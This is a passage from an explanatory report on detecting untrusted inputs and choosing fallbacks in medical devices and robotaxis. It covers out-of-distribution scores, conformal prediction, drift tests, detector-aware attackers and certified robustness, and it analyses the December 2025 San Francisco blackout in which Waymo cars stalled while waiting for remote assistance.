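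Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, compare the system's latest state with a weighted mean of the samples just before it, without using a detailed model. Unattacked values should lie close to that mean. They prove a limit on false alarms when attacks are intermittent and show that the method rarely misses an attack above a certain size. The proofs are for a linear system with random disturbances, which is at best a rough description of human metabolism. Smaller attacks can go undetected among ordinary noise, and glucose readings are very noisy.

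### Comparing independent sources

A second sensor can expose a false reading that looks plausible on its own, but random errors in both sensors limit how small a fault the comparison can detect. If two glucose meters have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 14 mg/dL. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off at a difference of about 42 mg/dL, so it would usually miss an offset of 30 mg/dL in one meter. With only two meters, the device also can't determine which one is wrong.

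Comparison fails when the same cause affects both sources. Fog degrades a camera and a lidar together, and an attacker may falsify both. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded driving scenes, and the attack deceived a perception model 85.5% of the time. The result shows that sensors can agree on an object that does not exist. Because Khan altered recordings and did not attack sensors on a road, the study is only weak evidence of how easily someone could do this to a moving car.

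The comparison is most reliable when two records should match exactly. *GlucOS* (2024), a system for automated insulin delivery, compares the commands entering the software that drives the pump with those leaving it. In a bench test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, the researchers added, dropped and modified commands. The check caught every manipulation and raised no false alarms. This perfect result is believable because copying a command involves no measurement noise. But if a false glucose reading led to a command for too much insulin, the check would pass it as long as it was copied correctly.

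### Scores for unfamiliar images

An image has no simple range to check, so researchers compute an out-of-distribution score from the network that classifies it. The simplest is confidence, the probability that the network gives to its favoured answer. With $z_k$ as the network's raw score for answer $k$, the confidence and a popular alternative called energy are

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{energy} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

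Confidence depends only on the gaps between raw scores. Scores of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do scores of 3 and −2. But the energy is about −10 for the first pair and −3 for the second. The higher energy, −3, indicates that the input gave the network little evidence for either answer.

Another family of scores measures distance in feature space. Before it answers, a network reduces the image to a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance compares the new features $f$ with the average $\mu$ for a class in the training data, and allows for how features vary together through their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

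$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}.$$

Temperature and pulse show why the covariance matters, since pulse normally rises with fever. Suppose their correlation is 0.8. A patient whose temperature and pulse are both 1.5 standard deviations above average is at a distance of 1.6. If the pulse is instead 1.5 standard deviations below average, the distance is 4.7, although each value alone is just as common as before.

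In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 such scores on medical images. They trained one network on microscope images of tumour tissue, one on frames from gallbladder operations and one on brain MRI scans. They then added related but unfamiliar images, such as those of other tumour types, other operations and brains with strokes. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar image is scored as more suspicious than a random familiar one.

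| Score | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confidence | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| ViM (features and raw scores) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Energy and confidence scores did about as well as guessing. One reason is that a network can assign higher confidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. When the surgery network labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic operations on pigs, which showed instruments not in its training data.

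Gutbrod and colleagues call the top score potentially misleading. It uses all layers, including the early ones, which respond to colours and edges, so it is very good at detecting a different scanner. It separated one set of tissue images almost perfectly when the scanner, the institution and the species had all changed. It did much worse on another set in which the cells differed but the scanner and institution were the same. The score is therefore weakest when a hospital needs a warning about an unfamiliar disease on its usual scanner.

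Detectors that use confidence or raw scores tend to work better than those that use features on everyday photographs, but this ranking doesn't hold for medical images. A maker who picked a detector from a general ranking could end up with one of the worst for medical images.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

Models can get unfamiliar images right, and they also fail on ordinary ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor to predict whether an object detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model and treats a mismatch as a warning. They set the cut-off so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

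Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test images. In the images that the new monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of them. Three standard out-of-distribution scores barely helped, raising the share only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. This is presumably because the detector often misses people who are small or partly hidden, which is too common in photographs for these scores to flag as unusual.

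Pedestrian detection motivated the study, but the images were general photographs rather than road footage. On images with rain, snow or fog, the monitor's advantage over the three standard scores shrank, with 71.4% against 67.3% to 68.3%. In the accepted test images, the detector still missed about one person in six.

The choice of what to treat as normal also matters when training detectors for falsified glucose readings. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of detector on data from 12 patients with type 1 diabetes, then retrained them on only the three patients whose glucose predictions were hardest to falsify. This raised the share of false readings caught by up to 27.5% for one detector and 16.8% for another, with little loss of precision. The third detector caught every false reading with either training set. Two of the three patients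 had unusually steady glucose levels, so the smaller training set may have defined normal more narrowly. With so few patients, it is hard to know whether the gain would hold for people with more erratic readings.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. If five models predict glucose levels of 108, 110, 111, 112 and 114 mg/dL, the spread is small. If they predict 80, 105, 130, 160 and 190, the training data probably contained few similar inputs, and the device can treat the wide spread as a warning.

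The method misses errors that the models share. Five models trained on the same X-rays may all have learned to rely on the hospital's marker, and so give the same wrong answer. Ensembles also need more computation than a single network. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which elaborate uncertainty methods did not consistently outperform a single network's confidence score.

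Abtahi and colleagues propose using ensembles to defend against data poisoning. A hospital would run the current version of a radiology model beside two older versions and models from other vendors, and radiologists would review cases where the current version disagrees with the others for particular groups of patients. This could reveal poisoning introduced by the latest update, but not poisoning present in every version. A good update should also change some answers, so reviewers would have to distinguish improvements from the effects of poisoning. The proposal is untested, and the researchers have not assessed its cost or whether it would work in a clinic.

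### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers in place of a single one, and sizes the set so that it contains the true answer at a chosen rate. The common "split" version has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model found the true answer unlikely, such as 1 minus its predicted probability.
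3. Find $q$, the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ from the bottom, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at most $q$.

The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{the set contains the true answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With 99 set-aside cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th lowest score. If the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely, the score of its true answer is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds even for a bad model, although its sets will tend to be large. A device can treat a set with several answers, or with none, as a sign that it should not rely on the model.

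Exchangeability fails when the new patients come from a different population, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls such violations all too common. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue images from three clinics. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer, met its target on new images from the same clinics. It fell short on images from two other clinics, and when the researchers changed only the proportion of tumour images. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage, but every new site would need its own labelled images.

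Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all patients. In a test on skin images, the sets covered melanomas too rarely, but overall coverage was still on target because they covered ordinary moles too often. The guarantee can also be nearly useless when there are only two possible answers. A device that outputs "benign or malignant" for 90% of patients and a wrong answer for the other 10% has 90% coverage.

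*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a small stress test of five models trained to recognise kidney disease in 400 patients from a hospital in India and then applied to 97 patients from Boston. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%, against a target of 90%. The test was harsh because seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data and were replaced with typical values from the Indian data, and because the share of patients with the disease fell from 62.5% to 23.7%.

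The sets often gave no warning of this failure. One model returned a single answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them, as it would have been if it had diagnosed kidney disease in everyone. Another returned an empty set for about half the patients, which a device could have treated as an alarm.

### Why most alarms are false when bad inputs are rare

Suppose a device receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 10 are bad. Its detector catches 99% of bad inputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It will flag about 10 bad inputs and 10,000 good ones, so the probability that an alarm is true is

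$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.001.$$

If someone took one minute to check each alarm, finding the 10 bad inputs would take about 167 hours. Staff would probably stop checking long before then. The detector already catches nearly all the bad inputs, so making it more sensitive would hardly help, and the false-alarm rate has to fall instead.

Requiring several independent checks to agree lowers it quickly. The table assumes that every check has the same 99% and 1% rates.

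| Checks that must all raise an alarm | Bad inputs flagged | Good inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

The benefit of a second check depends mostly on whether its errors are independent of the first check's. If a patient on steroids triggers a false alarm because the training data included no such patients, the next reading from the same patient will probably trigger one too. If half of all first false alarms repeated in this way, a second check would leave 5,000 false alarms instead of the 100 expected with independent errors. A finger-prick test after a suspicious sensor reading is therefore better evidence than a second reading from the same sensor.

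Repetition also takes time. Two more glucose readings take ten minutes, and a patient can usually wait that long. Two more camera frames at ten frames a second take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels about 3 metres. But a car still needs some such rule, because at that frame rate a monitor that wrongly rejects 5% of good frames, like the one for missed people, could raise 1,800 false alarms an hour.

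### Adding up weak evidence over time

Some faults never produce a single suspicious input. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, catches them by adding up small deviations in the same direction:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - k), \qquad \text{with an alarm when } S_t > h.$$

Subtracting the allowance $k$ at each reading keeps the sum low while the residuals $r_t$ are ordinary. Suppose each glucose reading is 6 mg/dL above the prediction of a physiological model. A limit of 15 on single residuals would never trigger an alarm. With $k = 2$ and $h = 20$, the sum grows by 4 at each reading and triggers an alarm at the sixth, after half an hour. Raising $h$ reduces false alarms but delays detection.

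*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a method for detecting unfamiliar traffic. The method monitors the errors in a car's predictions of how other road users will move, and detects when those errors start to follow a different distribution. The paper evaluates detectors by their worst-case average delay and mean time between false alarms, which are more useful to a designer than a percentage of frames. The method also allows ordinary errors to follow more than one pattern, because prediction is harder in some familiar scenes than in others.

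### Monitoring for drift

Over months, a hospital can compare a recent batch of inputs with a reference batch by means of a two-sample test. For averages, the usual statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}},$$

where each batch has mean $\bar{x}$, standard deviation $s$ and size $n$. The test converts $t$ into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal.

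*Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares average heart rates in intensive care stays from 2008 to 2010 with those from 2020 to 2022. The averages differed only slightly, but the p-value was 0.00000005. With enough data, even a small shift produces a tiny p-value. If heart rates have a standard deviation of 15 beats a minute and the average moves by one beat, the test statistic $t$ is 0.5 with 100 stays in each batch and 4.7 with 10,000. A large hospital will find statistically significant shifts in nearly everything, so it needs a second threshold for how large a shift must be to matter.

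Guan and colleagues describe the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves and so can detect a change in spread as well as in the average. The chi-square test detects changes in categorical data such as diagnosis codes. For images and other inputs with many dimensions, a monitor can train a classifier to tell old data from new. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference, and a high AUC means the data have shifted. In a system for diabetic eye disease, a classifier of this type detected changes in image quality and patient demographics better than traditional tests did, but it needed more data.

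A shift in the inputs does not always reduce accuracy. The Israeli health organisation Clalit uses a model to decide which patients with chronic illnesses nurses should follow up first. According to Noori and colleagues, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, in mid-2023, some months after a new test kit came into use. The test had little weight in the model, so the shift had little effect. The same change in a more important input could have altered the risk scores.

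Standard shift tests cannot distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, because they do not look at how the model uses each input. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight prediction tasks in supply-chain data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The tests detected a shift in all eight, but conformal coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. The strength of the detected shift had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage (at most 0.19). The data are not medical, but the reason for this mismatch also applies to medicine. Under concept drift, a model can also become wrong without any visible change in its inputs.

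A hospital can tell whether a model's accuracy has fallen only by comparing its predictions with true outcomes. If the model predicts events within 30 days, the hospital cannot fully score its predictions for at least 30 days. It also needs about 380 cases with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At ten cases a week, collecting them takes around nine months.

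The outcomes can also be misleading. If an alarm leads to early treatment that prevents the illness, the alarm looks false in the record. Patients without an alarm may never have the test that would reveal a miss. A hospital can reduce this problem by testing a random sample of patients regardless of what the model predicts, which costs money but also shortens the wait for outcomes. In the meantime, it can track the model's outputs. This would reveal a jump like the one in Epic's sepsis alerts, but not whether the extra alerts were correct.

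Many products seem to have no plan for detecting such inputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A fixed test of a detector uses attacks that somebody designed against the model alone. A real attacker may know or guess that there is a detector, and can treat it as one more constraint. If $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ its cut-off, the attacker's problem from the first section becomes

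$$\max_{d} \; J(\theta, x+d, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |d_i| \le e \;\text{ and }\; D(x+d) \le \tau.$$

An image has thousands of pixels, so many different changes may mislead the model, and the attacker needs only one that also keeps $D$ low. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten published detectors they tested, using attacks designed to evade them. Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can train substitutes for both the detector and the model.

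The attack tool searched only for readings that would mislead the glucose model, so the glucose detectors have not been tested against readings also chosen to evade them. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that fixed detectors of this kind cannot adapt to new attack strategies. Even the detector that caught every attack might therefore miss many if the attacker had a copy of it, and a fair test would include an attacker with that access.

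A detector that an attacker can evade may still be worth having, because evading it limits what the attacker can do. Suppose a check on glucose readings, taken every five minutes, limits an attacker to adding 1 mg/dL more with each reading. Adding 130 mg/dL then takes almost 11 hours, and the patient may well do a finger-prick test in that time. A glucose app also has far fewer inputs than an image classifier, which leaves the attacker less room to fool the app and evade the detector at once.

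### What certified robustness guarantees

Certified robustness replaces a test against known attacks with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a given input. For a linear model, the worst-case calculation in the first section provides this proof. In that example, no change of less than 0.01 per pixel can flip the answer, whatever the attacker knows.

Deep networks need more elaborate methods. One of them, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer has probability $p$ (above one half), the answer cannot change as long as the total change to the input is smaller than

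$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, that is a change of 0.0032 per pixel, less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The device can only estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

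The certificate guarantees that small changes to the input will not change the model's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. If the model mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue, the certificate shows that it would make the same mistake on slightly altered versions of the image. Each certificate also applies to only one input. A maker can report that 60% of its test images have a certificate of a given size, but the next patient's image may not have one, and the proportion may be quite different after a shift in the data.

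Such a certificate does not cover most of the attacks in the earlier sections. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, and a lidar attack removes an entire pedestrian from the sensor data. A dosing adviser might be proven to give the same advice when a reading changes by up to 10 mg/dL, which would help against sensor noise but not against a fabricated reading.

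## What should a device do once it distrusts its input?

Detecting a suspicious input helps only if the device has something safer to do next, called a fallback. The table compares five common fallbacks.

| Fallback | Medical example | Transport example | When it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | A dosing app recommends no dose | A car's speed-limit display goes blank | The user takes silence to mean that all is well |
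| Keep the last trusted value | An app keeps showing the last good glucose reading | A car estimates its position from the last good satellite fix | The true value has since changed |
| Switch to a simpler controller | An insulin pump returns to a preset rate | A traffic signal returns to fixed timing | The simpler controller uses the same bad input, or takes over too late |
| Ask a human | A ward system refers the case to a doctor | A robotaxi sends a question to a remote assistant | The human is busy, slow or wrong |
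| Stop | A pump suspends insulin | A car pulls over or halts | Stopping is itself dangerous |

### Withholding an answer or keeping an old one

Withholding an output works best when someone is waiting for it. A patient who opens a dosing app before dinner will notice that no dose appears. A missing alarm is much harder to notice, because a working alarm is silent most of the time. A sepsis monitor that detects unreliable data therefore has to display a fault message, which adds to the alerts that staff already receive.

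How quickly an old value becomes wrong depends on what it measures. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a device that holds a reading of 120 for half an hour will still be using it when the true level is 60. If a car loses its satellite signal at 60 km/h and its estimate of its own direction is off by one degree, it drifts sideways by about 0.3 metres a second, or half a lane in about six seconds. Held values therefore need an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes for glucose and a few seconds for a car's position.

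### Switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify fully with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A switch gives control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state which that controller can't keep safe.

Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can always avoid harm. The complex controller stays in charge only if every state that the system could reach before the next check is in $R$. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller could be full braking. With speed $v$, braking deceleration $a$, time $T$ between checks and distance $g$ to the obstacle, the learned planner may keep control while

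$$g > vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 60 km/h, with checks every 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is about 21.5 metres. If the obstacle is closer than that, the car brakes regardless of the learned planner's output.

Switching to a backup protects against a bad planner but not against a false distance reading. If a lidar attack hides a pedestrian and the car has no other way to detect them, the switch calculates the distance to something further away and leaves the planner in control. The backup is most useful when neither it nor the switch depends on the suspect input.

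Fixed signal timing meets the first condition because it needs no vehicle counts. In the Cologne simulation, however, the fixed timetable caused longer waits than the learned controller did under even the heaviest attack, though the timetable was probably a weak one. A designer should therefore compare the backup with the learned controller's performance under attack.

An insulin pump that distrusts its glucose readings can return to a preset rate, which doesn't depend on them. But injected insulin keeps working for hours, so if false readings have already led to an overdose, the preset rate adds more insulin to it. The pump therefore has to account for the insulin already in the body and switch before there is too much for the preset rate to be safe.

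### Where stopping is dangerous

Suppose a pump normally delivers one unit of insulin an hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for correction doses, a half-hour pause leaves glucose about 25 mg/dL higher than it would have been, which is rarely dangerous. A six-hour pause leaves it about 300 mg/dL higher, and by then a person with type 1 diabetes could be developing ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. A short pause is therefore a good response to a suspicious high reading if someone checks the reading soon.

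A car that stops in a traffic lane is immediately in danger. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, that some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and that there were minor collisions. Police said nobody was injured. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind.

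Standards for automated driving call the intended end state a minimal-risk condition, in which the vehicle is stopped and stable and the risk of a crash is reduced. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith has campaigned for four years to add a minimum standard to this definition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, level 3, if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. Level 3 cars need a human who is ready to take over.

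A stopped car can still run out of battery, and then it can't move aside when the road clears. Waymo cars caught in gridlock on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery, according to Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*.

No single safe state suits every device. An insulin pump can suspend delivery fairly safely for a few minutes, but doing so for hours is dangerous. A car in a fast lane must leave it within seconds, but can then stay parked for much longer. A pacemaker cannot safely stop pacing a patient who depends on it.

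### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage became significant at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later at around 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic signals went dark.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then crosses in turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company added these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

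Waymo (2026) gave this timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or recalling them to depots. It resumed service in most areas the next day.

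Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. According to Waymo, more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times by SFCTA's count.

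The 1,593 stops are a poor measure of the harm. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as congestion. The count also does not show how long each stop lasted. A car that eventually drove on may have blocked a junction for two minutes or for 40, and at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The effects on emergency services are clearer. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

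The city also had trouble reaching the company. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road. A Waymo spokesperson had told Fortune (2025) that the company "closely coordinated" with city officials throughout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, conceded at the hearing that "we did not perform well in that regard".

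### How the backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests its staff received, but a made-up example shows why the delays could grow so quickly. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait $600/40 = 15$ minutes.

More generally, if requests arrive at rate $\lambda$ and staff answer them at rate $\mu$, the wait after $t$ minutes of overload is

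$$W = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu} - 1\right)t.$$

When requests exceed what the staff can handle by 50%, the wait is half as long as the overload has lasted. If requests fall to 20 a minute after the surge, the staff still need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog.

The formula assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car sends no new requests. In a fleet of 800 cars that sends 60 requests a minute when all of them are moving, the backlog would level off at about 267 cars. The other 533 would then send 40 requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer. But at any moment a third of the fleet would be standing still, many probably at junctions.

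The order in which staff answer requests matters too. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a car's request first achieves nothing if the car is stuck behind another Waymo. Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

### Was it a software failure?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". He is right in that the cars did what their designers intended. But according to Waymo's filing, the cars are designed to wait until an assistant has dealt with their requests. They can therefore block the road if an answer takes ten minutes instead of ten seconds.

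A time limit could be set on how long the car waits for an answer, after which it would treat the junction as a four-way stop or pull over. Neither option is completely safe. The first could send the car across when it has not determined whether it should cross, and in a traffic jam there may be nowhere to pull over.

Waymo called the outage a unique challenge, but Koopman considered the failure entirely foreseeable. He seems to have the better case, since a power cut or an earthquake would affect many signals at once. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley had recommended in a paper that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. A simulation with several hundred cars and a realistic number of assistants would probably have exposed the backlog.

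Waymo has since made two main changes. An internal alert now tells staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so they can respond earlier. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars at dark signals there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as product director Chinmay Jain said at the hearing (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

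The second change addresses the cause of the backlog by removing most of the requests, but it also removes a human check. Suppose glare hides a working red light inside a marked region. A car that expects dark signals could be more likely to treat the junction as a four-way stop while vehicles on the other road have a green light. Waymo would need to show that this mistake is rare enough to justify the faster crossings.

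The change also applies only to dark signals, so it could not prevent the blocked streets in the San Francisco floods of November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) compares that incident to the blackout.

### When one cause hits every device

A fallback that handles isolated failures can fail when many devices need it at once. Suppose each of those 800 cars normally requests help once every 40 minutes, for an average of 20 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. Staff who can answer 40 a minute have a margin of more than four standard deviations and would look overstaffed for years. A blackout that makes every car request help three times as often produces the 60 requests a minute in the example above.

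Requests with a shared cause don't even out the way independent requests largely do, so a company would never find this weakness in data from ordinary days. It has to estimate the load separately for each plausible shared cause, such as a power cut, a flood, a faulty software release or the loss of a mobile network. Losing the network would cut off remote help altogether. Smith points out that if the blackout had disabled wireless communications, no number of assistants could have reached the cars.

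A single cause can also disable several fallbacks at once. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed its answers to the first responders' hotline, so the city could not promptly report stuck cars when it most needed to. The company had also begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because the blackout affected its facilities.

Hospitals also need a rule for which patients to retest first, written before any equipment fails. Suppose a laboratory discovers that an analyser has been reading low since the morning. If only one patient is affected, the laboratory should repeat the test. If 400 are affected and the remaining analyser can run 40 tests an hour, retesting everyone will take ten hours, not counting new samples.

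With enough warning, an operator can withdraw its whole fleet, as Waymo did before the Bay Area storms of late November 2026. The L.A. Times reports that the mayor's office had been discussing the storms with the company for several days. Withdrawing the fleet avoids the queue completely, but it requires a forecast, and nobody forecast the substation fire. It also causes more hardship as people come to depend on robotaxis, especially if they need one to leave a flooded area.

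California has tried to give officials more control through rules that require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials issue electronic orders to clear vehicles from an area (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Faster responses would have helped in December, but a car that is waiting for a remote assistant or has a flat battery still needs someone to move it. After more gridlock on 4 July 2026, Lurie asked the state for further standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

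### What can people take over?

A device that falls back on asking a human can still fail, because people are unreliable at rare, sudden or repetitive tasks. One reason is alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear too many needless alarms respond slowly, turn them down or ignore them. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical action. It had received 98 reports of alarm-related events over three and a half years, and 80 of those events ended in death. The reports are evidence of a real danger, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because hospitals report such events voluntarily and not all of them involved fatigue.

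A monitor that raises many false alarms can make a device less safe, even if it catches nearly every bad input, because staff may stop reading its alerts. Nurses at Michigan complained about Epic's sepsis alerts in 2020 and got the hospital to pause them. When staff stop reading alerts without telling anyone, the hospital's official fallback no longer works.

People can also trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right, but for only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. This was an experiment, not routine work,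 but such large drops suggest that a doctor's review is weak protection against a plausible wrong answer. They are also a reason for caution about the insulin adviser whose recommendations physicians almost always adopted.

Remote assistance can create the reverse problem, in which a machine follows a mistaken human. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies questioned assured the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It contrasts these assurances with the school-bus incident in Austin, in which a Waymo car acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer. A car that requests help because it can't interpret a scene has little basis for rejecting the answer. But it could require stronger evidence for the riskier option, for example by staying stopped as long as its cameras still showed a possible stop arm.

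How long a person needs to take over depends on what they have to do. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control of a simulated car at 70 mph when there was no emergency. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. A driver therefore can't take over in time to avoid a pedestrian who appears 40 metres ahead, so the car has to brake by itself.

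Remote assistants usually advise a car without steering it, so transmission delay matters less than it would for a remote driver. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Even the longer delay is much shorter than a queue of several minutes. The same page reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose to Markey's office.

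## How do makers and regulators find these failures before and after sale?

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars mostly did what their designers intended, and the trouble came from how the cars and the remote assistants worked together. A maker can look for such problems before sale by analysing the design and testing the product. US regulators review some of this work for medical devices, but for cars they mostly act after something has gone wrong.

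### Listing what can break

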